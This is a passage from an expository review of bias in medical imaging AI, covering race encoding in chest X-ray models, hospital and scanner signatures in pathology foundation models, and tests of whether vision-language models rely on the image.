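Real embeddings spread such information over hundreds of numbers, and two heads can weight the same numbers differently. If the average embedding of healthy patients differs between two groups by a vector $\delta$, a linear head with weights $w$ gives them average scores that differ by $w \cdot \delta$. That product can be zero even when $\delta$ is large enough to make race easy to predict from the embedding. Even a nonzero product may not be due to race, since $\delta$ includes every other average difference between the groups, such as age.

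### How well a model can read race from an X-ray

In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans with high accuracy. Radiologists cannot do this, and nobody had known that it was possible. According to Glocker and colleagues, Gichoya's group also trained race-prediction layers on top of frozen disease-detection models. These layers could predict race even where race and disease were poorly correlated, and Gichoya's group concluded that such models risk using race in their decisions.

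The signal is spread across the image. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, a review, describes work by Banerjee and colleagues in which networks could predict race from images so degraded that experts could not recognise them as medical. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a study that predicted race from the distribution of grey levels alone. They also cite evidence that the radiograph's view contributes a lot to the signal, so part of the apparent racial signal comes from how technicians took the image.

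Yang and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero on 480 MIMIC-CXR images, balanced by sex, age and race. A linear head on the frozen model reached an AUROC of 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists, each with over ten years of chest imaging experience, labelled the same images and did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. The comparison was uneven because the head had learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no training for a task they never do. Yang and colleagues suggest that encoding demographic information might drive CheXzero's underdiagnosis gaps, but this test did not measure whether the model uses that information in diagnosis.

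An AUROC of 0.78 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Glocker and colleagues trained classification heads to predict race on four frozen networks of the same design and tested them on CheXpert.

| What the frozen network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
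| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

One way to check whether a disease detector could be using race is to train a second classifier, or "race head", to predict race from the detector's features. Glocker and colleagues compare this method to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. If the race head fails, the diagnostic head has no race information to use, but if it succeeds, that proves little about whether the diagnostic head uses race. Features from a network trained only on photographs, which cannot have learned to diagnose by race, predicted race about as well as a disease detector's features did.

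A network trained on disease, sex and race together had an AUROC for race about 0.17 higher than race-prediction heads fitted to the ordinary disease detector, so the detector had captured far less about race than it could have. The jointly trained network was no better at detecting disease, which suggests that the extra information about race did not help.

These were conventional networks, and foundation models may differ. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined the features of one foundation model for differences between sexes and races. According to Sutariya and Petersen, the race differences were more pronounced in that model than in a conventional disease detector.

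### Comparing what the encoder holds with what the head reads

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and use on the same MIMIC-CXR embeddings. They took 24 patient characteristics, including sex, age, race and 20 diagnoses from hospital records. For each one, they estimated by regression how the embedding changes with the characteristic, subtracted that part and retrained the disease head. With $X$ for the embeddings and $\hat{X}(a)$ for the part predicted from characteristic $a$, their measure of use is

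$$\text{dependence} = \text{AUROC}(X) - \text{AUROC}(X - \hat{X}(a))$$

The main analysis covered ten findings and six encoders that were not pretrained on MIMIC-CXR. Linear heads predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing information about sex lowered disease AUROC by less than 0.001. They predicted race with an AUROC of 0.83, and removing that information lowered disease AUROC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The best predictor of the drop was how strongly a characteristic was associated with the finding among the patients, which explained about half of the variation.

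Kim and colleagues also found that CheXzero's AUROC differed between race groups by 0.059 on average, but removing race lowered its overall AUROC by only 0.0013. Across the six main encoders, removing race narrowed the gap between race groups only from 0.071 to 0.070. They conclude that the gap does not come from linear use of race.

However, AUROC is poorly suited to detecting such use. Race is a category, so the subtraction moves every embedding in a group by the same vector. Unless the head is retrained, every score in the group then moves by the same amount, and the AUROC within that group cannot change. Yet the race gaps in chest X-ray models are mostly gaps in error rates at a shared threshold, which a uniform shift in a group's scores can cause.

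The overall AUROC is not much more sensitive. In the earlier worked example, with equal numbers of patients and the same disease rate in groups A and B, removing group B's shift halves that group's false positive rate but raises the pooled AUROC only from 0.915 to 0.921. Kim and colleagues therefore have good evidence that race adds little to accuracy, but much weaker evidence about whether it moves patients across the threshold. They also point out that their method removes only linear information. A small neural network could still predict race from the altered embeddings with an AUROC of 0.91.

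### Changing the training, the patients or the image

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, designed a test that looks at error rates directly. They gave a conventional network one encoder and two heads, one for the disease and one for age. At each training step, the encoder's weights $\theta$ change by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(\nabla L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda \nabla L_{\text{age}})$$

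where each $L$ is a head's loss and $\eta$ is the step size. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the encoder to hold more information about age, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes it to hold less. The researchers trained 125 networks, with 25 values of $\lambda$ and five random starts for each. They then checked whether networks that encoded more about age also had error rates that varied more with age. If the two rise and fall together, the network is probably using age as a shortcut.

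For fluid around the lung in the NIH collection, there was a small but statistically significant rank correlation (0.22) between how strongly a network encoded age and how unequal its errors were across ages. Patients with fluid were about three years older than those without. When Brown and colleagues dropped images until the difference was 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages, it was no longer significant. Age encoding alone is a poor measure of unequal performance. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the skewed data.

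Brown and colleagues ran the same test for race on CheXpert networks that detect an enlarged heart. The correlation was 0.47, and some networks with less race information had more equal errors without losing accuracy. This is evidence that a chest X-ray model can use race as a shortcut. However, the test does not measure how much of the gap the shortcut causes, and Brown and colleagues warn that it can give misleading results when a subgroup is small.

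Glocker and colleagues matched the race groups in MIMIC-CXR by age and disease rate, which changes the test patients but not the model. On CheXpert, the same matching seemed to remove the "no finding" gap entirely. The gap for fluid around the lung remained there too, with an AUROC of 0.85 for Black patients, 0.87 for White patients and 0.88 for Asian patients. The model's use of race could explain the remaining gap, but so could label errors or an unrecorded difference between the groups.

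A third approach is to remove parts of the image that may carry the signal. Sutariya and Petersen trained conventional networks on MIMIC-CXR images after blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them (masking), cropping to a rectangle around the lungs, or evening out local contrast. They tested the networks on CheXpert.

| Images | AUROC for race | AUROC for disease | AUROC gap between races |
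|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast adjusted | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping to reduce racial shortcut learning, but cropping did not reduce race information at all on the MIMIC-CXR test images. Masking removed the most race information but did not narrow the gap between racial groups, while contrast adjustment narrowed it slightly without removing any race information. If race encoding were driving these gaps, they should have narrowed as race information decreased.

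### Chest drains and tumour mutations

Models can also use non-demographic features, such as chest drains, as shortcuts. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, so many X-rays with that label also show a tube, which is much easier to detect than a thin rim of air. Suppose 70 of 100 test images with a pneumothorax show a drain, and a model flags 67 of those but only 15 of the 30 without one. Its overall sensitivity is 82%, but its sensitivity is only 50% in untreated patients, the ones an alert could help. If women in the test set were less likely to have a drain, the model would also miss a larger share of cases in women, even without using sex as a signal. Yang and colleagues (2025) name such support devices, along with demographics, as a possible source of CheXzero's underdiagnosis.

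In pathology, the shortcut can be another property of the tumour. Developers train models to predict biomarkers, such as BRAF gene mutations, from ordinary tissue slides because molecular tests are slower and more expensive. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice in more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model can therefore score well on BRAF by learning to recognise MSI.

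A hypothetical example shows how well this can work. Of 1,000 tumours, 200 have MSI. Half of those 200 have the BRAF mutation, as do 5% of the other 800. A model that detects MSI perfectly and nothing else flags 100 of the 140 tumours with the mutation and 100 of the 860 without it, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. However, the model gives the same score to every tumour within each MSI group, so its AUROC is 0.50 both among tumours with MSI and among those without it.

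Dawood and colleagues tested models within such subgroups and found that accuracy fell substantially among tumours with MSI and among high-grade breast cancers, according to the University of Warwick's press release on the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. Some of that drop may occur because tumours within a subgroup resemble each other and are harder to tell apart. But a second comparison supports the shortcut explanation. For some biomarkers, the models scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for a prediction from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record. Dawood and colleagues conclude that current models cannot replace molecular tests but could, with caution, help decide which tumours to test first.

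### When age is a legitimate clue

MSI is a poor substitute for BRAF because doctors need to know about the mutation itself. Whether a model should use age is harder to judge, because doctors use it too. In the dermatology images that Brown and colleagues studied, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other conditions, and a dermatologist who ignored age would make more mistakes.

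Suppose acne accounts for 30% of cases among 20-year-olds at a clinic and 3% among 60-year-olds. One patient of each age has a photograph that is ten times as likely with acne as without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of acne is 81% for the younger patient and 24% for the older one. A model that gives these scores is calibrated at both ages, but with a threshold of 50% it will miss many older patients who have acne.

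Brown and colleagues would call the use of age a shortcut if it makes errors less equal without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable. This definition allows for legitimate clues, but whether the use of age counts as a shortcut depends on where the developer measures performance. In their skewed chest X-ray data, the age difference raised the average AUROC from 0.882 to 0.901. The gain came from an association they had created by dropping images, and the gain would disappear at a hospital without that association. The use of age is therefore a fault if the association does not hold at the hospital using the model, or if the model gives age more weight than the association justifies.

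The model's use of age can also be a fault if the doctor then adjusts for age again. If the dermatologist assumes the 24% is based on the photograph alone and lowers it for the patient's age by the same factor, the estimate falls to about 2%. The developer has to tell users whether the score already takes age into account.

Even when a model uses age correctly, older patients with acne are worse off, but removing the age information may not help. Brown and colleagues' networks were considerably less sensitive to acne in older patients, yet networks that encoded less about age did not reliably have more equal errors. The correlation between age encoding and unequal errors was 0.18, which just missed significance and was close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for fluid around the lung. If the model's use of age is not the cause, acne may look different in older skin, or the training data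 may contain too few examples of it. Collecting more images of older patients with acne would then do more good than hiding their age from the model.

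## Hospital and scanner signatures

Images also carry medical-centre signatures, which are traces of a hospital's equipment and procedures that a model can detect. Such a signature can cause a harm called institutional bias, in which a model's output for the same disease depends on which hospital made the image. A signature does not always lead to bias, just as a model can encode race without using it. Researchers can test for institutional bias more directly than for racial bias, because they can prepare the same tumour in two laboratories, or scan one slide on two scanners, and check whether the model's output changes.

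### How the trace gets into the embedding

Before a tissue sample becomes an image, technicians preserve it in chemicals, cut it into sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, and stain it. The usual stains are haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. Thicker sections look darker, and laboratories use different staining recipes and dye batches. Scanners then add differences in colour, resolution, compression and image processing. The combined differences can be visible to the naked eye. In Camelyon, a public collection of lymph-node slides from Dutch hospitals, tiles from Utrecht are markedly more purple than tiles from Nijmegen (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026, *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*).

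Pathologists learn to ignore differences in stain colour, but self-supervised pretraining does little to make a network ignore them. DINO methods train a network to produce similar outputs for two crops of the same image and different outputs for different images. Both crops have the same stain and come from the same scanner, while most other slides in the training data differ in at least one of these, so stain colour helps the network match the crops. Developers can reduce this effect by randomly changing the crops' colours, but both crops still share the scanner's sharpness and compression.

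Embeddings can reveal a slide's hospital even when the network was pretrained without pathology slides. Grisi and colleagues predicted the hospital of each Camelyon tile from the tiles with the most similar embeddings. Averaged over the two hospitals, accuracy was 91% for a network pretrained only on everyday photographs and 91–100% for 20 pathology encoders. The hospital signature is therefore already easy to detect in the images, and most pathology encoders make it easier to detect.

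### The robustness index

High accuracy at guessing the hospital does not establish that the hospital matters more than the tissue. The robustness index compares the two. For each tile, software finds the $k$ tiles with the most similar embeddings, leaving out tiles from the same slide. It then counts the neighbours of the same tissue class from another centre (SO) and those of another class from the same centre (OS). The index adds up these counts over all tiles $i$:

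$$\text{RI} = \frac{\sum_i \text{SO}_i}{\sum_i (\text{SO}_i + \text{OS}_i)}$$

The score ranges from 0, where tiles are similar only because they come from the same hospital, to 1, where they are similar only because they show the same class of tissue. It excludes neighbouring tiles that share both hospital and tissue class, or neither, because it is impossible to tell which of the two explains their position.

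A breast cancer tile from hospital A might have 61 neighbours. Of these, 40 show breast cancer from hospital A, 6 show breast cancer from other hospitals, 14 show other cancers from hospital A, and 1 shows another cancer from another hospital. The tile's index is then 6/(6 + 14) = 0.3.

An earlier version of the index gives a very different number. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) introduced it in January 2025 as the number of neighbours of the same class divided by the number from the same centre. For the tile above, that is 46/54, or 0.85. This ratio can exceed 1, so its values are not comparable with current ones.

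The current index also has weaknesses. It ignores how far away each neighbour is, and it leaves out any tile that has no SO or OS neighbours. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues found that only 10–46% of tiles contributed, depending on the encoder, so two encoders may receive scores based on different tiles. They propose a margin that every tile has:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{\text{OS}} - d_{\text{SO}}}{d_{\text{OS}} + d_{\text{SO}}}$$

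Here $d_{\text{OS}}$ and $d_{\text{SO}}$ are the average distances to the five nearest neighbours of each kind, and a positive margin means that tissue matters more than hospital. The two measures rank encoders almost identically, but the margin also identifies individual tiles at risk. Virchow2 tied for the highest median margin on Camelyon, yet 13% of its tiles had a margin of zero or less, compared with 99% for Hibou-L, another pathology encoder.

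### Ten models, then twenty

de Jong and colleagues tested ten pathology models on 2,000 tiles from TCGA, covering five cancers and five centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1 on the original ratio, at 1.2. With Phikon-v2, a model from the French company Owkin, a linear head identified the centre of 99% of tiles but the cancer type of only 83%.

They also examined how the centre contributed to errors. Their classifier gives each tile the most common label among its nearest neighbours, so mistakes come from neighbours with the wrong label. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of those neighbours would come from the tile's own centre. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

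de Jong and Teuwen then worked with a Berlin group on PathoROB, a public benchmark that appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. It contains about 100,000 tiles from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the work with the company Aignostics. All 20 models tested had robustness deficits, and their embeddings revealed the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

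Larger models trained on more diverse data did best on PathoROB, as did vision-language models. Aignostics has a commercial interest in the benchmark because it uses PathoROB scores to promote its model, Atlas 2. But Grisi and colleagues, who work at a Dutch hospital, also found traces of the medical centre in every encoder they tested.

### How a correlation in the training data becomes an error

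Mistakes like the one with the malignant tile can arise when hospitals contribute different mixes of diagnoses. Suppose a developer trains a tumour detector on 200 tiles from each of two hospitals. Hospital A supplies 180 tumour tiles and 20 normal ones, and hospital B supplies the reverse. The embedding reveals which hospital a tile came from, so the head can learn that tiles from B are nine times as likely to be normal as to show a tumour.

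A new tile then arrives from hospital B, and its tissue is five times as likely to occur with a tumour as without one. The head multiplies this ratio by the tumour odds it learned for hospital B, 1/9, which gives a probability of 36%, so the software calls the tile normal. The same tissue from hospital A would get 98%. If half of the new tiles from hospital B actually show tumours, the correct probability is 83%. A test set with the same lopsided mix as the training data would not expose this fault, because using the hospital improves the head's accuracy there.

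Grisi and colleagues repeated a PathoROB experiment that creates this situation deliberately. They raised the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training data from 0 to 1 in steps, without changing the total number of images or the overall share of each diagnosis and hospital. (In the example above, the correlation is 0.8.) They then tested the heads on balanced data from the same hospitals.

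On prostate biopsies, MOOZY lost an average of 6.5% of its above-chance accuracy over the whole range, the least of four whole-slide models, while Prov-GigaPath lost 24.5%. Among the 20 tile encoders, those with a higher robustness index lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.86–0.92. Developers can therefore use the index to identify encoders likely to lose more accuracy before they train a head.

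### The same tumour, prepared or scanned twice

Predictions can depend on the laboratory even if nobody has built such a correlation into the training data. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) compared images of the same colorectal tumours from 2,875 trial patients. A British laboratory had cut, stained and scanned a 4-micrometre section of each tumour. A Norwegian laboratory stained a second, 5-micrometre section and scanned it on five scanners.

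Heads trained on eight encoders sorted patients by expected survival. Two images of the same patient led to the same class 85–91% of the time for six of the encoders, 82% for Phikon-v2 and about 75% for Hibou-L. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the two sections, but scores also varied among the five scans of the Norwegian section, which show identical tissue.

AUROC can hide this kind of fault. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 encoders on 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital, each scanned on five scanners. AUROC changed little between scanners, but calibration shifted, so one threshold could flag more patients on one scanner than on another, as with group B in the earlier worked example. Vision-language models seemed more robust here too,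 but they were not among the most accurate. Unlike PathoROB's developers, Thiringer and colleagues found no simple link between robustness and the size of the model or its training data.

### Sarcomas stained in 30 laboratories

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most encouraging evidence in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of sarcomas (cancers of soft tissue and bone) and tumours that resemble them. They chose one tumour of each of 14 types, cut 30 thin sections from each tumour, and sent each of 30 British hospital laboratories one section per tumour to stain. They then scanned all the slides on three scanners.

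In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings from UNI2 and TITAN, a whole-slide model, the slides grouped by diagnosis, with no visible pattern by staining laboratory. The UNI2 embeddings also separated by scanner, forming three smaller clusters within each diagnosis. The TITAN embeddings hardly separated by scanner.

This design has an advantage over PathoROB's. Slides from different hospitals usually come from different patients, but here every laboratory received nearly identical tissue, so differences between patients could not be mistaken for differences between laboratories. However, there was only one tumour of each type, so slides that grouped by diagnosis also grouped by patient, which makes the biological signal look stronger than it would in routine use. A two-dimensional map can also fail to show a trace of the laboratory that a linear head would detect.

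Chai and colleagues trained classification heads for foundation models on slides from one London hospital and tested them on 813 slides stained at 74 institutions. Average accuracy across 14 diagnoses fell from 93% to 87% with TITAN and from 94% to 84% with UNI2, while a conventional network's fell from 82% to 47%. Foundation models therefore seem to reduce the loss of accuracy without eliminating it. The patients also differed between the two sets of slides, so staining may not explain the whole drop.

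### Correcting the slides, the embeddings or the head

A simple remedy is to train the head on slides from more places. Chai and colleagues added 121 slides from other laboratories to the 835 from their own hospital. Accuracy on the outside slides improved significantly with three of the six foundation models, including UNI2, though these three became slightly less accurate on the home hospital's slides. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) likewise reports rapid improvement when the training data include even a small fraction of slides from the hospital where the model is tested.

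Other methods are meant to remove the signature. Stain normalization shifts the colours of each slide towards a reference before the encoder processes it. It does not correct differences in sharpness or compression, and it can remove colour that matters for the diagnosis.

Batch correction changes the embeddings instead, shifting and rescaling them so that every hospital has the same average and spread. This can remove part of the disease signal. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 for normal tiles and 1 for tumour tiles, and 80% of hospital A's tiles show tumours, compared with 20% of hospital B's. The hospitals' averages are then 0.8 and 0.2. Subtracting them puts tumour tiles from A at 0.2 and normal tiles from B at −0.2, which shrinks the difference between them from 1 to 0.4. The correction can take the diagnosis into account, but a hospital does not yet know the diagnoses of its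 new patients.

PathoROB's developers tested both methods. BIFOLD says such corrections reduce the risk substantially but not completely. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark paper, reports that stain normalization and batch correction together did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

Adversarial removal trains a small network, called an adapter, between the frozen encoder and the head. A second classifier is trained to predict the hospital from the adapter's output, and the adapter is trained to make that classifier fail while keeping the diagnosis accurate. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, reports that the hospital became much harder to predict and that disease classification stayed as good or improved. However, a different classifier might still identify the hospital. When Kim and colleagues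 removed linear information about race from chest X-ray embeddings, a small neural network could still predict race.

Henriksen and colleagues left the trace in the embedding and trained the head not to use it. They gave the head several scans of the same tissue and added two penalties to its loss, one for giving the scans different final scores and one for representing the same spot differently internally. Agreement between images of the same patient rose above 93% for six of the eight encoders.

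The researchers repeated the experiment with a second task, predicting whether early colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. With Virchow2, agreement rose from 80% to 97% and AUROC from 0.63 to 0.73. These results are stronger evidence than a better robustness index because they measure the predictions directly. However, the method requires scans of the same slides from several scanners. The best weight for the penalties also ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the encoder and task, and too large a weight made the predictions less accurate.

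### Fine-tuning the encoder

Changing the encoder itself could help every product built on it, and two studies did this. In July 2026, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reported results for ten encoders. Later that year, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduced the SPECTRA method and applied it to seven. The table gives the robustness index, averaged over three PathoROB datasets, for the five encoders in both studies.

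| Encoder | Before | July method | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The average index across all ten of Filiot and colleagues' encoders rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The 43% performance gain they report on other benchmarks is an improvement in leaderboard ranks; the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose only from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100. Filiot and colleagues, who work at the company Waiv, released two of the improved encoders but did not describe their training method, so other researchers cannot apply it to their own models.

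SPECTRA's developers published their method and code. They used a public collection in which each of 16,278 spots of tissue appears in 91 versions, one for every combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. The network receives a tile in one version and has to find the same spot among 900 tiles in another version. Ordinary pretraining lets the network benefit from traces of the stain and scanner. Here they can't help it choose, because all 900 tiles have the same stain and scanner. Training changes fewer than 5% of the encoder's weights.

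The index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366. These gains are somewhat inflated because the developers used the index itself to choose which version of each encoder to keep. Results also improved on tests that were not used to make that choice. Average AUROC on 38 slide-level tasks rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038. But calibration worsened for four of the seven encoders, and scores on a set of TCGA tiles fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points.

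That last result has two possible explanations. Each source code in TCGA stands for one institution's samples of one cancer type, so the code also identifies the cancer. The original encoders may have scored well partly by recognising the institution, in which case the lower scores after fine-tuning are more accurate. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have removed useful information about the tissue. The SPECTRA paper reports that its experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

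### Traces in radiology images

X-ray machines and scanners also leave traces in their images. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network that could identify almost perfectly whether an X-ray came from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection or PadChest. A model trained on these collections together could therefore learn each hospital's disease rates.

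Foundation models' embeddings retain traces of the hospital and scanner an image came from. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a linear classifier used embeddings of a different set of chest X-rays to identify the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 86% accuracy. Always guessing the most common manufacturer would be right 32% of the time. For the institution, out of 37, accuracy was 47%, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common one.

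*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that conventional networks lost accuracy on images from a different scanner in 11 of 14 comparisons. The losses were worst for MRI, moderate for X-rays and smallest for CT. A likely reason is that CT measures tissue density on a fixed scale, while the brightness of an MRI scan depends heavily on the machine and its settings.

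However, CT embeddings are still affected by this problem. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) tested whether embeddings could retrieve matching cases, and every model performed close to chance. The paper suggests that the scanner and its settings can give two scans similar embeddings even when the patients have different diseases, and it recommends that hospitals keep searching by keyword.

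*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) tested whether pretraining creates the signature in brain MRI. Linear classifiers were trained to predict which of six sites a scan came from. With embeddings from a model pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, the score was 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Embeddings from an untrained copy of the model worked equally well, as did the scan itself shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, although the shrunken scan predicted the patient's sex with a score of only 0.33. Adjusting the embeddings for age, sex and diagnosis hardly changed the result, so the signal seems to come mainly from the equipment and its settings, although head movement and other unrecorded differences between patients could still contribute.

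Rahbar then removed the directions in the embedding that best predicted the site. This did not harm a classifier that gave each scan a single label, but it made the model worse at outlining structures in the brain.

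## Whether a model's answer depends on the image

A classifier that picks up a scanner's signature still uses the image, but a vision-language model also receives a question and can sometimes answer correctly from that alone. Suppose a test asks whether pneumonia is present in 100 chest X-rays, 80 of which show it. A model that always answers yes would score 80% and outscore a model that uses every image and is right 75% of the time.

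Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A model that always answers yes scores only 50%, because its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%. But a model that has learned how common each finding is can score well without using the images. Suppose a test has 100 questions about fluid around the lung, 90 with the answer yes, and 100 about fractures, 10 with the answer yes. A model that always says yes to fluid and no to fractures has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% across the whole test, so its balanced accuracy is also 90%.

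A wrong answer alone is also not enough to tell whether the model used the image. A model ignores the image if it would give the same answer for any image. It misreads the image if its answer depends on the image but is wrong, as when it mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung. It invents a finding if it reports something the image does not show, and either error can lead to this. Researchers test whether a model used the image by keeping the question the same, changing the image and checking whether the answer changes.

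### Swapping the X-ray

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer et al., 2026), a separate study from the one on race and gender, ran such tests on eight publicly downloadable systems. Five were vision-language models, two of them medical (MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B). Two were language models that received only the question. The eighth was a vision-only reference, RAD-DINO with one head per finding, that received only the image.

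The systems answered 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. In 452 of them, the finding is present and a radiologist has drawn a box around it. Another 1,400 use 50 positive and 50 negative X-rays for each of 13 findings, plus 100 normal X-rays. The other 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray accurately, and 576 of those sentences contain a deliberate error.

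For the 1,852 questions about findings, the researchers replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, once with the same label and once with the opposite label. They then looked only at the set $C$ of questions that a system had originally answered correctly. With $a_j$ for the original answer to question $j$, their main measure is

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\#\{j \in C : a_j^{\text{opposite}} \neq a_j\}}{|C|} - \frac{\#\{j \in C : a_j^{\text{same}} \neq a_j\}}{|C|}$$

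The opposite-label flip rate is the share of answers that change under the opposite-label swap. The unrelated-image answer rate is the share that stay the same under the same-label swap. The full name of the difference is the swap specificity premium.

If the vision-only reference correctly classifies an X-ray as showing a pneumothorax, its answer should stay yes when the X-ray is replaced with another patient's that also shows one, and change to no when the replacement doesn't show one. Of the 1,337 questions the reference answered correctly, it changed its answer on 59.5% when the replacement had the opposite label and 17.7% when it had the same label, a difference of 41.8 points. On this measure, a perfect system would score 100, and a system that always gives the same answer or answers at random would score 0.

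| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed | Changed, opposite label | Changed, same label | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only reference | 72.2* | 66.0* | 59.5 | 17.7 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 63.4 | 53.6 | 22.3 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 61.0 | 48.4 | 25.7 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 48.9 | 15.0 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
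| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3 | 53.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 40.7 | 43.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*This includes only questions about findings. All values are percentages, except the premium, which is in points. Gemma's premium covers only the questions it answered under all three conditions.

LLaVA-Med ignored the image and answered yes to every question it answered. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed, and it answered yes to only 8.4% of the questions about findings. The other three vision-language models used the image. Each of the eight systems stayed in the same category on 1,380 questions from CheXpert.

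Lotfinia and colleagues stress that even the systems that use the image keep about half of their correct answers under the opposite-label swap. But a system may keep its old answer because it misreads the new X-ray, for which the opposite answer is correct. The reference was correct on 59.5% of the opposite-label X-rays and 82.3% of the same-label ones. The average, 70.9%, is close to its balanced accuracy of 68.5% on the original X-rays. The swaps are therefore good for detecting systems that ignore the image, but among systems that use it, they mostly measure accuracy again.

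A positive premium does not prove that a system found the disease, either. The replacement X-rays match the originals only on the label in question, so an answer can depend on other features, such as a chest drain or the radiograph's view. On questions where all three X-rays had the same view, the premiums of the four systems that use the image ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 points, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 across all questions.

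### How a model without images beat two with them

MedGemma-27B scored 55.3% without receiving any images, more than LLaVA-Med and Mistral. It did so by answering yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings. It therefore scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding is always present, but only 46.4% on the 1,400 where positive and negative X-rays are nearly balanced. Its overall score is unimpressive, since answering no to everything would have scored 52.0%. LLaVA-Med and Mistral both scored below 52.0%, so the comparison mainly shows how poorly they did.

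On the 1,976 questions that require the image, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's. On the report sentences alone, Gemma's and Qwen's ordinary accuracy was about 29 points higher than the text-only model's, but neither had significantly higher balanced accuracy. Most of those sentences contain an error, so a system can raise its ordinary accuracy just by answering "no" more often.

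Removing the image is a simpler test than swapping it, but the result depends on the model's default answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues showed the systems random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that use X-rays answered no to every question about a finding that they answered at all. The correct answers that stayed the same were therefore exactly those that had already been no. Gemma usually declined to answer when shown the cat, typically with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

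### Hiding the finding

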